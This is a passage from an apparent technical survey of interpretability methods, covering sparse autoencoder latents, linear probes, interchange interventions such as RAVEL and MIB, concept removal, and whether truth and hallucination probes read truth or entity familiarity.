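A case counts as absorption only if a linear probe on the same activations classifies the word correctly. In such cases, the information is present in the activation, but the SAE has assigned it to a different latent. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs had first-letter latents that matched the probes' average F1.

For latent B, the researcher can train an ordinary probe for European capitals, leaving Paris out of the training data, and test it on Paris. If the probe succeeds, Paris shares something with the other capitals that latent B misses. This could still be a cue, such as being a large European city, so the researcher should also test the probe on the near misses from the coverage test. To find which latents carry the information, the researcher can multiply each latent's activation by the dot product of its direction and the probe's.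 A large contribution from a "Paris" latent would suggest absorption.

Finding a latent for one entity also doesn't rule out a general concept. Chanin and colleagues cite work that broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The stored entries for athletes can similarly be sums of shared vectors. Entity latents are also weaker evidence about a model than the entity cells of Yona and colleagues, because the cells are neurons in the model itself, while latents belong to a separate network.

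### How well probes on latents generalize

A *sparse probe* uses only a few latents instead of the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues picked up to 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these sparse probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including athletes' sports and places in Manhattan. The sparse probes did better on 2.2% of the datasets. They also had no overall advantage when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

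Stronger baselines also explained much of an earlier result in favor of SAEs. When the sparse probes could use every token of a text instead of only the last one, they outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a suitable way to use every token.

The sparse probes also generalized worse overall than ordinary logistic regression. The researchers tested this on eight datasets where they changed the test texts, for example by translating them, altering the spelling of names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Dropping latents whose labels looked irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the changed texts had lowered it. The main problem was that relevant latents, like the one for "living room", didn't activate on the new texts.

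*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model represents a question as answerable and found more mixed results. On familiar data, the best latents reached about 0.8 accuracy and linear probes about 0.9. On new kinds of questions, performance varied widely for both, and a few latents did as well as the probe.

Linear probes can also fail on new combinations of known features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both linear probes and SAEs failed this test in synthetic data with more features than dimensions, while a slower method that searches for the best sparse description of each input succeeded.

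The sparse probes may have done poorly partly because a category rarely corresponds to a single latent. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) counted the latents needed to cover 95% of the words in each part of speech, and found that some categories needed only a few and others many more. A set of 498 latents classified the parts of speech about as well as the whole SAE, and 12% of them served more than one category. The same count works for entities. If covering 95% of held-out capitals takes nearly one latent per city, the SAE has no general latent for capitals, and an ordinary probe is the better test of whether the model represents them as a group.

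Sparse probes are still useful for finding the cues that distinguish the classes in a dataset. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent with an AUROC of 0.82 that responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a period. The researchers could have found this without an SAE, since an ordinary probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation when run on other text.

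## Intervening to see what a direction changes

The activation along a direction can track whether a city is in Asia, across thousands of cities, without affecting the model's answers about them. To test whether the model uses the direction, a researcher can change the activation along it and see which answers change.

An *interchange intervention* does this by copying part of an activation from one input into another. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, explain it with Paris and Tokyo. To test a feature that supposedly stands for the continent, the researcher would:

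1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the activation at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of". At "Paris", replace the value of the continent feature with Tokyo's and leave the rest of the activation alone.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check whether the model still answers "French".

Suppose we replace the feature's value for Paris with its value for Tokyo, then ask the model which continent Paris is on and what language its people speak. If the feature contains only the continent, the answers are "Asia" and "French". If the replacement carries over Tokyo's whole identity, the answers are "Asia" and "Japanese".

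A feature in these experiments is usually a set of directions. If the rows of a matrix *W* are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new activation at "Paris" is

*h*′ = *h*(Paris) + *WᵀW*(*h*(Tokyo) − *h*(Paris)).

Intervening on one direction moves the activation for Paris along that direction until its value there matches Tokyo's. If the intervention uses as many directions as the activation has numbers, it replaces the whole activation with Tokyo's.

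A researcher could test a latitude probe by moving the model's activations along a single direction, the probe's weights scaled to length 1. If the model's answers stay the same, it may still use latitude, because the best direction for reading a property isn't always the best one for changing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites several studies that found such a difference. Training can tilt a probe's weights to cancel out other things that vary in the activations. This makes the probe more accurate, but moving the activations along those weights may then change the wrong things.

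### Swapping one attribute or a whole identity

RAVEL, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues built around this test, gives a feature two scores and averages them:

Cause = share of questions about the target attribute that the model answers with the source's value,

Iso = share of questions about the other attributes that it still answers with the original entity's value,

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

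Iso, short for isolation, is an average over the other attributes. The table shows what each kind of replacement should do to Paris when Tokyo is the source and continent is the target attribute.

| Replaced part | Continent | Country | Language | Cause | Iso | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A direction the model ignores | Europe | France | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole vector | Asia | Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
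| Only the continent | Asia | France | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the whole vector gives a Cause of 1, because the model now gives Tokyo's continent, and an Iso of 0, because it also gives Tokyo's country and language. This pattern is characteristic of an entity representation. Whatever later layers look up or extract from the vector belongs to Tokyo, so all the answers change together, much as recall about Obama collapsed when Yona and colleagues suppressed his entity cell. Intervening on a concept feature should change only one answer.

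Averaging Cause and Iso gives 0.5 both for a direction that carries an entity's whole identity and for one that has no effect, so the two scores need to be reported separately.

A feature that encodes a city's country can look like one that encodes its identity if the model infers the continent and language from the country. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing pairs of cities in the same country. Replacing New York's identity with that of Los Angeles should change the time zone the model gives for New York, while replacing its country with that of Los Angeles should change nothing.

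### What the benchmark found

RAVEL covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B only on entities and questions it handled well, including 800 cities on which it was 97% accurate. A failed swap is therefore unlikely to mean the model didn't know the fact.

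The benchmark has two data splits, one that holds out entities and one that holds out question templates. With new templates and familiar entities, ordinary linear classifiers were at least 99% accurate on every attribute, even the past tense of verbs. With new entities, their accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 18% for its latitude and 0% for past tenses. The classifiers could memorize the past tense of each familiar verb, but a new verb's past tense was never among the training labels. The latitude figure isn't comparable with Gurnee and Tegmark's R² because these classifiers treated latitudes as unordered labels and got no credit for near misses.

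The methods differ in how they find the feature to swap. *Distributed alignment search* learns *W* by gradient descent, so that the model gives the source's value after the swap. Its multi-task form also trains the model's other answers to stay the same:

loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes.

The comparison uses linear probes to find the directions whose removal makes an attribute hardest to predict. Another method selects individual neurons, which are single numbers in the activation vector. The table gives the average of Cause and Iso over all five entity types, in percent, and each score separately for unseen cities.

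| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts | Cause, unseen cities | Iso, unseen cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42 | 35 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 | 24 | 82 |
| Linear probes | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46 | 52 |
| Neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61 | 53 |
| Neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 | 60 | 64 |
| Alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73 | 51 |
| Alignment search, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57 | 90 |

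Swapping the whole vector scored 40.5% and 39.5%, below the expected 50%. This is probably because the swap covered only the last token of the name at one layer, and the model may read some attributes from other tokens or layers.

As expected, the methods trained on the swaps did best. The SAE latents scored nearly 50%, mostly because they changed very little. Their language feature left the other attributes unchanged in 92% of cases but changed the language in only 5%.

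Verbs come closest to a pure identity pattern. On unseen verbs, the past-tense feature from ordinary alignment search had a Cause of 92% and an Iso of 12%, so it evidently carried over the whole verb. When the multi-task form penalized this, Iso rose to 88% and Cause fell to 1%. Almost every verb has a different past-tense form, so it may be impossible to swap that form without swapping the verb itself.

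Some features worked much better for familiar entities than for new ones. The multi-task search found a feature for laureates' country of birth that changed the answer in 73% of cases with new questions about familiar people, but in only 28% with new people. The feature for gender did about equally well on both (73% and 78%). The birth-country feature therefore looks partly memorized, although the choice of layer may also have contributed to the gap. Huang and colleagues used layer 7 for laureates, and in their tests on cities, features from early layers failed on new entities.

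For a city's country, the best layer was 16. Cause was already fairly high at layer 8, but Iso rose from about 0.5 there to about 0.8 at layer 16. A swap at layer 8 may still carry over some of the city's identity, from which later layers retrieve other attributes. That would fit the studies of factual recall.

The result for latitude bears on whether a latitude probe adds up country features. On unseen cities, the multi-task feature for latitude had a Cause of 48% and an Iso of 91%. Suppose it worked by replacing the country. In the 48% of cases where the latitude changed, four of the other five attributes (country, continent, language and time zone) should then have changed too, unless the cities shared them. For cities that differ on all four, Iso could be at most

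1 − 0.48 × 4/5 ≈ 0.62.

The actual Iso is much higher, which suggests that Llama-2 can use latitude separately from country when answering questions about latitude. The feature still failed about half the time, and it could span hundreds of directions, whereas a ridge probe uses only one.

### Later benchmarks

Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL to SAEs, using three attributes of cities and three of laureates. They trained a mask to choose which latents to swap, whereas Huang and colleagues had used a classifier. Matryoshka SAEs did best, and SAEs with more than 400 latents active at once tended to beat sparser ones. For comparison, they also combined multi-task alignment search with a mask, which scored 0.87.

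Absorption is probably not the main cause of the SAEs' failures, because *C²R* reduced absorption and the RAVEL score stayed about the same. It could still explain some of them, since copying an Asia latent from Delhi to Paris would do nothing if the latent were off for Delhi.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, tested continent, country and language in two newer models. Half of its questions were about the target attribute and half about another one, so an intervention that does nothing scores about 50%. These are the percentages at each method's best layer.

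| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment search | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Alignment search again did best, this time when trained on both kinds of question. SAE latents did no better overall than neurons, and for country and language they hardly improved on swapping the whole vector. Swapping the whole vector may have scored above 50% because some pairs of cities share a continent or language.

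Alignment search needs a label giving the correct answer for every swap. Muratore and Mathis look for a feature without these labels, using a list of possible answers and the model's own probabilities for them instead. On the MIB benchmark, their method did about as well as alignment search when both had the same amount of data and training.

### Attributes that won't come apart

A country determines its continent, so if an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, a model that knows geography can't easily keep Paris in Europe, and changing both answers may be correct. A country feature's low Iso for continent is therefore weak evidence of an entity representation. The reverse test is fairer because Asia doesn't determine Japan, so a continent feature that also changes the country from France to Japan has changed too much.

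Huang and colleagues found that intervening on the continent feature from ordinary alignment search also changed the time zone 62% of the time. This may be partly because time zone names like "America/Chicago" often begin with a continent. Multi-task training greatly reduced such side effects and separated language from continent, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the cause is how Llama-2 stores these attributes.

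Iso is an average over the other attributes, so it can hide a large effect on one of them. If a latitude feature always changes the longitude but never the other four attributes, its Iso is still 0.8. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for every pair of attributes.

Researchers also have to decide how much a side effect should count. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looked for a language feature in Llama-3.1-8B using five training pairs about language for every one about other attributes. This ratio favors changing the language over keeping everything else the same, so two searches on the same model can find different features if their ratios differ.

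### Removing a concept

A researcher can also try to delete a concept instead of replacing it. *Amnesic probing* trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and repeats this until a new probe can no longer read the concept. If the model then does worse at its task, researchers usually conclude that it had used the concept.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose that a model predicts snow from a climate feature *c*, where positive means cold, and ignores a latitude feature *l*. Because cold cities tend to be far north, a probe for latitude might learn the direction 0.6*c* + 0.8*l*. Removing this direction changes the climate feature to

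*c*′ = *c* − 0.6(0.6*c* + 0.8*l*) = 0.64*c* − 0.48*l*.

A cold city with *c* = 1 and *l* = 2 now has a climate value of −0.32, so the model no longer predicts snow. The removal has damaged the climate feature and made the model's predictions depend on latitude.

A better probe wouldn't necessarily avoid this. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes trained to maximize the gap between two classes. If the correlated feature helps separate the hardest examples, giving it some weight widens the gap.

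They then tested classifiers that should not have relied on the concept, because it had only one value in their training data. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words like "nobody". Removing the concept should have made no difference. But whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that these classifiers relied on the concept.

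Stopping the removal early is not a safe solution either. In a synthetic dataset, the classifier was more sensitive to the concept when its accuracy began to drop than it was before the removal.

Latitude is correlated with country, climate and language, so removing it can easily remove information about them too. To check for this, a researcher could first train a classifier only on cities at about the same latitude, for example to tell whether a city is on the coast, and then remove latitude. If the classifier's accuracy drops, the removal has destroyed something else. Interchange interventions can also transfer correlated features, but Iso will detect this for the attributes it covers.

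### Effects that the search creates

Alignment search looks for any direction that produces the desired answer, so it may find one the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The example below uses the numbers from that paper's toy model, as presented in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026).

Suppose an activation has three numbers, *h₁*, *h₂* and *h₃*, and going from Europe to Asia changes it by (1, 0, 1). The model's score for "Asia" is 2*h₂* + *h₃*. The score doesn't depend on *h₁*, and *h₂* doesn't change with the continent, so normally only *h₃* makes the score differ between continents. Swapping only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation by (½, ½, 0), which raises the score by 2 × ½ = 1. Swapping the whole activation also raises it by 1. The direction therefore looks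 like a perfect continent feature, even though swapping along it leaves *h₃* unchanged.

According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, such directions are likely in many MLP layers and less of a problem in the sum that passes from layer to layer, where RAVEL makes its swaps. Tanyel and Ayvaz found related problems in that sum too. They compared alignment search with whole-activation swaps at 18,221 places in six small models, and the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even together with another part of the text, but swapping along the learned direction did. Most of those effects were small, and their median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

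Swapping one part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, because the other parts can have the opposite effect. To a first approximation, the effects of swapping parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of swapping everything. If one part raises the score for "Asia" by 3 and the rest lowers it by 2, the whole raises it by 1. Ordinary alignment search favors larger effects, so it tends to find the part that raises the score by 3. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess over the whole activation's effect disappeared.

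They recommend reporting the whole-activation swap next to every learned effect. The swap is a good reference for Cause, though it is bound to fail on Iso. If replacing Paris's whole vector with Tokyo's at layer 20 doesn't change the continent the model gives for Paris, a learned feature that does change it at the same layer is no evidence that the model uses that layer for the continent. This check wouldn't catch the toy example, where the two effects are equal. It is also harder to apply to scores like RAVEL's that only count correct answers, because two interventions can both score perfectly even if one has a much larger effect.

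Another concern is that the model may never have processed anything like the new activation, which mixes two others, because no real city is in both France and Asia. Tanyel and Ayvaz relate their results to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which distinguishes between harmless departures from normal activations and departures that open hidden pathways. They also cite a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that these effects can be evidence of causal structure that the model has but doesn't normally show, rather than illusions.

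### Use and source

Even a perfect score on Cause and Iso doesn't show where the model got the value. In MIB's description of the task, each city has a continent, a country and a language, and the model retrieves the one the question asks for. A model that memorized each city's continent separately would fit this description if it stored all the continents in the same format, as the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues did with random facts. Testing on cities held out from the search for the feature doesn't change this, because the language model encountered those cities in training.

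A swap can help answer this question if the source's value comes from the text. The researcher could write a passage that places an invented town in Kenya, save the activation at a later mention of the town, and copy only its continent feature to "Paris". If the model answers that Paris is in Africa but still gives French as its language, it uses the same feature for continents stated in or inferred from the text as for those it recalls. If the swap works only between famous cities, the feature may be specific to recalled facts. Before concluding that, the researcher should check that the model can name the invented town's continent, and that copying the town's whole activation to "Paris" changes the answer.

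## A worked case: do truth probes detect truth or recall?

Language models state false answers as fluently as true ones, so a probe that reads truth from the activations could warn users about errors. Several groups have reported such probes. But "Oslo is in Norway" is true, unlike "Oslo is in Peru", and it also pairs two names that the model has memorized together. A probe can score well by detecting either property, and we can tell which one it detects only when the model has memorized something false.

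Some truth probes classify statements that people wrote, and others classify the model's own answers. The evidence for a general concept of truth is much stronger for statements people wrote.

### Probes on written statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to label statements as true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each topic in turn. Labels the network memorized for one topic would be of little use on another.

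Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough models represent truth linearly. Their probe needs only two averages:

*w* = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth probes fail on simple changes to the statements, such as negation.

Garg trained classifiers on only the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements to test how well the wording predicts whether a statement is true. Accuracy was close to chance on most datasets, such as 0.46 for cities and their countries. But it reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two sets of number comparisons, where the number words determine the label. A high probe score within either of those sets is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

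Transfer between datasets is more informative because wording cues from one dataset rarely help with another. The table compares the accuracy of Garg's text classifiers with that of Marks and Tegmark's probes on two Llama-2 models.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
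| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probe's transfer from number comparisons to translations is hard to explain without something like a truth direction. The text classifier performed at chance, and the training statements name no people or places whose familiarity the probe could have learned to detect.

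Training on "larger than" statements alone gave a very different result. A classifier can learn from these statements that a large first number usually means "true". This rule is backwards for "smaller than" statements, and the text classifier got every one of them wrong. The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 suggests that it learned much the same rule.

Negation can mislead a probe in a similar way. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *z* be +1 if the city really is in the country named and −1 if it isn't. For "Oslo is in Norway", *t* = *z*. For "Oslo is not in Norway", *t* = −*z*. Suppose the probe's score is

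score = *a* · *t* + *c* · *z*.

On plain statements the score is (*a* + *c*)*t*, so any mix of the two weights gives the right sign. On negated statements it is (*a* − *c*)*t*, which has the wrong sign when *c* is larger than *a*. The 70B probe's accuracy of 0.37 on negated cities fits this pattern. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements in the training data, *z* averages out of *w*, leaving truth, which may be why probes trained on both did so well on negated translations.

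A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements may partly detect the model's recall that the two names in a statement go together. Adding negated statements to the training data seems to remove much of this problem.

### Where a truth direction could come from

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer model to show how training can produce a truth direction. In the model's training text, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is processing can predict the next words better. The model memorized individual facts within a few steps, then slowly learned to separate true from false linearly.

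A direction learned this way would represent a general concept. But it would depend on whether a statement matches what the model has stored, so a probe using it would presumably label a falsehood "true" if the model had memorized that falsehood.

Probes may also detect likelihood, since true statements are often more likely text than false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. It scored close to 0.98, about as high as a probe trained in that format, but the paper warns that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In the same paper, however, a probe that separated falsehoods people of some era believed from other falsehoods had a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so what makes a falsehood plausible seems to differ from what the truth probe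 reads.

Recall is much less of a concern when the answer depends on premises in the prompt. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen3 model to tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The probe was 89.8% accurate on argument structures absent from its training data, while the model's own answers to the same items were right half the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 overall and 0.897 on items where the false conclusion nearly always had the same words as the true one in a different order. It was lowest, at 0.76 to 0.81, when the false conclusion swapped one entity for another. This result shows that activations can contain a judgment the model computed from the text, although the judgment here is about logical validity, not factual truth.

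### Familiarity with the entity

A probe that works well on written statements may not work as well on a model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues argue that earlier studies often used unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits what they show about text the model generates. One difference is that many of a model's own errors concern entities it has learned little about. A hallucination probe, which detects a model's false answers, can therefore score well by reading how familiar the entity is to the model.

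The AUROC can be high even if the probe has no information about the answers, because it measures only how often a right answer outranks a wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model answers one question about each of 100 famous people and gets 80 right, then one about each of 100 obscure people and gets 10 right. A probe gives every famous person a score of 1 and every obscure person a score of 0. If we draw a right answer and a wrong answer at random:

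- In (80/90) × (90/110) ≈ 73% of cases, the right answer is about a famous person and the wrong one about an obscure person, so the ranking is correct.
- In about 25%, both are famous or both are obscure, so the scores tie.
- In the other 2%, the ranking is backwards.

The AUROC is 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.85. Among the famous people alone, it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Gottesman and Geva (2024) showed in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* that models contain this kind of familiarity signal. Their probe, KEEN, reads only the activations at the entity's name in "This document describes [entity]", averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. From these it predicts the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly. They used 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and tested the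 probe on entities that weren't in its training data.

Across six models, KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. But raw page views may be too weak a baseline, because when Gottesman and Geva predicted the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna-13B, a rescaled popularity measure reached 0.65 and KEEN 0.66. Fine-tuning gives better evidence that KEEN measures more than fame. After Llama-2 was trained on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, KEEN's scores for those entities rose, while scores for others tended to fall.

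KEEN gives each entity one score, so it can't distinguish a model's right answers about Napoleon from its wrong ones. It shows how well a hallucination probe could perform before the model has processed a question.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found single SAE latents for familiarity, which they describe in *Do I Know This Entity?* They sorted basketball players, movies, cities and songs by whether Gemma 2 could state their attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent they calculated

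separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it,

and the reverse for latents that respond to unknown entities. They then picked the latent whose lowest separation across the four entity types was highest. This is a good way to find a general feature, because a latent that responds only to famous players would score badly on songs. One of the latents they found was active for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another for the correctly spelled player and the real Beatles song.

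These latents also affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question about unknown entities. Increasing this latent could also make the model refuse questions about a well-known player, and increasing the known-entity latent could make it invent facts about a made-up one. The changes were about twice the size of a normal activation, so, as with the entity cells, it is unclear how much the model's normal behavior depends on these latents. Familiarity is thus a concept feature that the model can use, but it is distinct from truth.

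### Familiar entities and wrong answers

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same entities. Brzezinka asked four Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous entities, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Linear probes at the end of the question separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 at every model size. For athletes, they separated famous from obscure real people equally well, so the probes weren't just detecting odd-looking invented names.

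All five of the smallest model's sampled answers were acceptable for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, compared with 33 for the largest model. The smallest model therefore had an almost perfect familiarity signal for people it usually described wrongly.

Probes trained to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes gave inconsistent results. The highest score was 0.93, for the largest model, but its wrong-answer group had only nine athletes. In the smallest model, where the two groups were most balanced, the probe scored 0.58, lower than the 0.68 from a run with shuffled labels. A shuffled run can score this high because researchers report the best of dozens of layers, and with few entities one layer will usually do well by chance. Brzezinka calls the 0.93 suggestive, which seems right.

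A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), suggests that familiarity depends on training exposure. Familiarity scores rose with an entity's Wikipedia page views in models adapted to Polish (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57), but hardly at all in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 (at most 0.11). In one pair of models, continued training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. Changing the activation along the familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to 0%.

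### Errors that the model recalls

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether probes detect truth or recall. It separates errors based on stored associations with the person in the question from errors made without them. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may generate the true statement that he taught there and the false statement that he was born there. If it has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston, it may generate the statement that she was born in Portland only because Portland is a plausible city.

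Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and sorted the errors as follows:

1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token after the question.
2. Block attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that later positions can't draw on what the model retrieved there, and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.
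4. Call an error *associated* if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Replacing activations at the name or at the last token affected associated errors in much the same way as correct answers, so both seem to come from the same recall circuit. Unassociated errors depended much less on the name.

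They then trained detectors separately for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
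| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The high scores for unassociated errors are partly a result of how the errors were sorted. Errors counted as unassociated if they depended little on the name, so a probe that detects this dependence will separate them from correct answers. Popularity alone also reaches 0.87. Relative to that baseline, the best probe, at 0.93, closes a little under half of the gap to a perfect score of 1.

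The low scores for associated errors are more informative, because every one of these errors depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, which should have helped a probe somewhat. Still, 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the activations contain something that separates associated errors from correct answers. It could be a weak truth signal, or it could be the type of question, if associated errors are more common for, say, spouses than birth dates.

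Associated errors made up about 1% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors on questions about the least popular people and 29% on questions about the most popular. For the least popular people, 5% of its answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. People probably ask about famous subjects more often, so a detector tested mainly on obscure ones will perform better in testing than in use.

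Refusal training showed the same difference. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. When they trained it on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish between these two groups. When they trained it on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

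### How the two sets of results fit together

These results are compatible with Marks and Tegmark's. If the truth direction reflects whether a statement matches what the model has stored, a probe using it can correctly label "Oslo is in Peru" false and still label a false birthplace true when the model recalls that birthplace. Cheang and colleagues didn't test this, since they trained new probes instead of applying a direction learned from written statements.

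Their probes also seem to read the end of the question, before the model produces its answer. Orgad and colleagues, whose work *Not One Belief* (2026) summarizes, found that truthfulness signals concentrate in the answer tokens and that a model may encode the right answer while producing a wrong one. A probe on the answer tokens might therefore catch more associated errors. But Orgad and colleagues also found that such probes generalize poorly from one dataset to another, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same problem.

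More recent work mostly agrees with Cheang and colleagues. Brzezinka's follow-up cites their result as converging with its own. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong trivia answers by moving activations along a hallucination probe's direction. They tried six strengths in each of seven models and corrected none of the answers. This is what we would expect from a probe that reads familiarity, since making an entity look familiar doesn't supply the missing fact. However, they changed only one layer at one position, so the intervention may have been too limited. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector of errors than the probe.

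### A test set for truth probes

A test set can separate truth from familiarity if it contains enough cases where the two differ. The most useful cases pair popular entities with wrong answers that are associated with them, or obscure entities with correct answers.

| Entity | Model's answer | Score from a truth probe | Score from a familiarity probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular | Right | High | High |
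| Popular | Wrong but associated | Low | High |
| Obscure | Right | High | Low |
| Obscure | Wrong | Low | Low |

The researcher can calculate an AUROC from the two middle rows alone. It is the probability that a right answer about an obscure entity scores higher than an associated error about a popular one. A perfect truth probe would get 1, and a pure familiarity probe would get 0. In the example with 200 people, the probe with an overall AUROC of 0.85 would get 0 on this test.

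Associated errors are easy to find. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied questions about films, songs and basketball players. Roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named a more popular entity than the right answer. Wrong answers also often appeared with the entity in Wikipedia more frequently than the right answer did, such as a film's producer instead of its director. Models tended to give such answers a higher probability, at least for films and songs, so these cases test whether a probe reads truth or only the model's confidence.

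Right answers about obscure entities are harder to collect. If a model gets 5% of these questions right, getting 200 right answers requires about 4,000 questions. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, so the researcher should keep only the ones the model repeats when the question is reworded, and leave out questions whose answer is easy to guess from the entity's name.

Pairs of answers about the same entity give an even cleaner comparison. If a model names a person's spouse correctly but their mother incorrectly, the person's fame can't explain a difference in the probe's scores. The set should contain as many right answers as wrong ones for each type of question, or the probe can improve its accuracy by detecting the question type.

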